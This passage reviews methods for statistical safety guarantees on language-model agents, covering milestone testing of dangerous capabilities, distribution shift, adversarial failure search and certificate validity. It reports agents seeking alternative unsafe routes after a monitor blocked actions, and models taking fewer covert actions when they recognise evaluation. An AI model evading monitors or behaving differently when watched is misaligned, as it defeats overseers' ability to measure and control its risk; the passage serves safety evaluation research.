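Few researchers have tried to give agents probabilistic guarantees. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans, and classified only ProbGuard as probabilistic. Thirteen used temporal logic, which can express rules such as "log in before reading the data". The count of probabilistic studies is probably too low, since a later search by the same group found ten relevant papers that the review had missed. One of them, ShieldAgent, also weighs its rules probabilistically, according to Wang and colleagues.

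The review also describes an experiment in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in 20 without a safety violation or a mistake, because they looked for other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single result, but it suggests that a low failure rate for individual actions can't replace tests of whole tasks.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

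Testing whole tasks takes many full runs because each run is only one sample. If 300 runs take 1,000 steps each, the testers have 300 independent outcomes, not 300,000, because each step in a run depends on the earlier ones. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from such dependent records as an open problem for language-model agents.

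Evaluators who want to show that an agent can't complete a dangerous task sometimes divide the task into milestones. They then run the agent several times from a prepared starting point just before each milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what follows if the agent fails every time, where success is the dangerous outcome.

Their example is a task with four milestones that Phuong and colleagues used in 2024 to test two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. Both models failed all ten runs at each milestone. At 97.5% confidence, each model's forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task would show only that this chance is below 8.8%,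 so dividing the task appears to make the evidence far stronger.

An agent in use may try many times, however, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty failures guarantee that its chance of completing the task within 185 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the guarantee covers only 10 attempts.

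The difference is much larger for long campaigns. To limit the chance of completion to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 failed test runs if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if failures erase none of it. Agents that can save files and notes may be closer to the second case.

Both calculations assume that, whatever happened earlier, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in a test from the prepared starting point. Suppose that in 8% of campaigns the agent chooses an approach that gets it past every milestone, and in the rest it fails at every one. If each test starts with a fresh choice of approach, the success rate at each milestone is 8%. Multiplying the four rates gives about 1 in 24,000, but the agent completes the whole task in 8% of campaigns. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests can't check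 this assumption. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can be lower than the real success rate.

### When use differs from the tests

All these bounds require the cases in use to come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a maintenance policy ruins every old machine and no others, and 0.5% of the fleet is old. Its failure rate is 0.5%, so a certificate for 1% is correct. If the owner later buys a fleet in which 20% of the machines are old, the policy will ruin 20% of that fleet. If no kind of case becomes more than w times as common as in the tests, the failure rate is at most w times the certified one. Here w is 40, so the certificate guarantees only a rate of at most 40%. An owner who doesn't know an upper limit on w has no guarantee for the new fleet.

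Some users look for failures on purpose. Nazeri and colleagues' search found harmful answers with 1,000 tokens that random sampling would probably have missed in a million attempts. Their search had access to the model's internal activations, which an ordinary user doesn't have, but a user can keep rewording a prompt until something works. The average failure rate over typical prompts doesn't limit how often such a user succeeds. Testers can include attacks in the test distribution, but the bound then covers only attacks like those, not ones invented later.

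Lamb and colleagues note that a judge's certificate is valid only while the model it checks keeps the same weights, developer instructions, method of choosing words and distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, the developers have to calculate a new certificate. That is easy if it takes 300 runs, but a developer who updates a model every month would need 36 million clean runs a year to keep certifying a failure rate below one in a million.

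Even a small update requires extensive retesting to keep the certificate. If the old and new versions behave differently in at most a fraction η of runs, the failure rate rises by at most η. But to preserve a certified failure rate of one in a million, the developer would have to show that η is below one in a million, which takes about as many runs as testing the new version from scratch.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated. A bound from such tests is then correct for tests but may not hold in real use, and more tests of the same kind make it more precise without correcting this error. Testers can make recognition harder by drawing their cases from real requests. For an agent that acts over many steps, they also have to simulate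 how the outside world responds to it, and any flaw in the simulation can reveal that it is a test.
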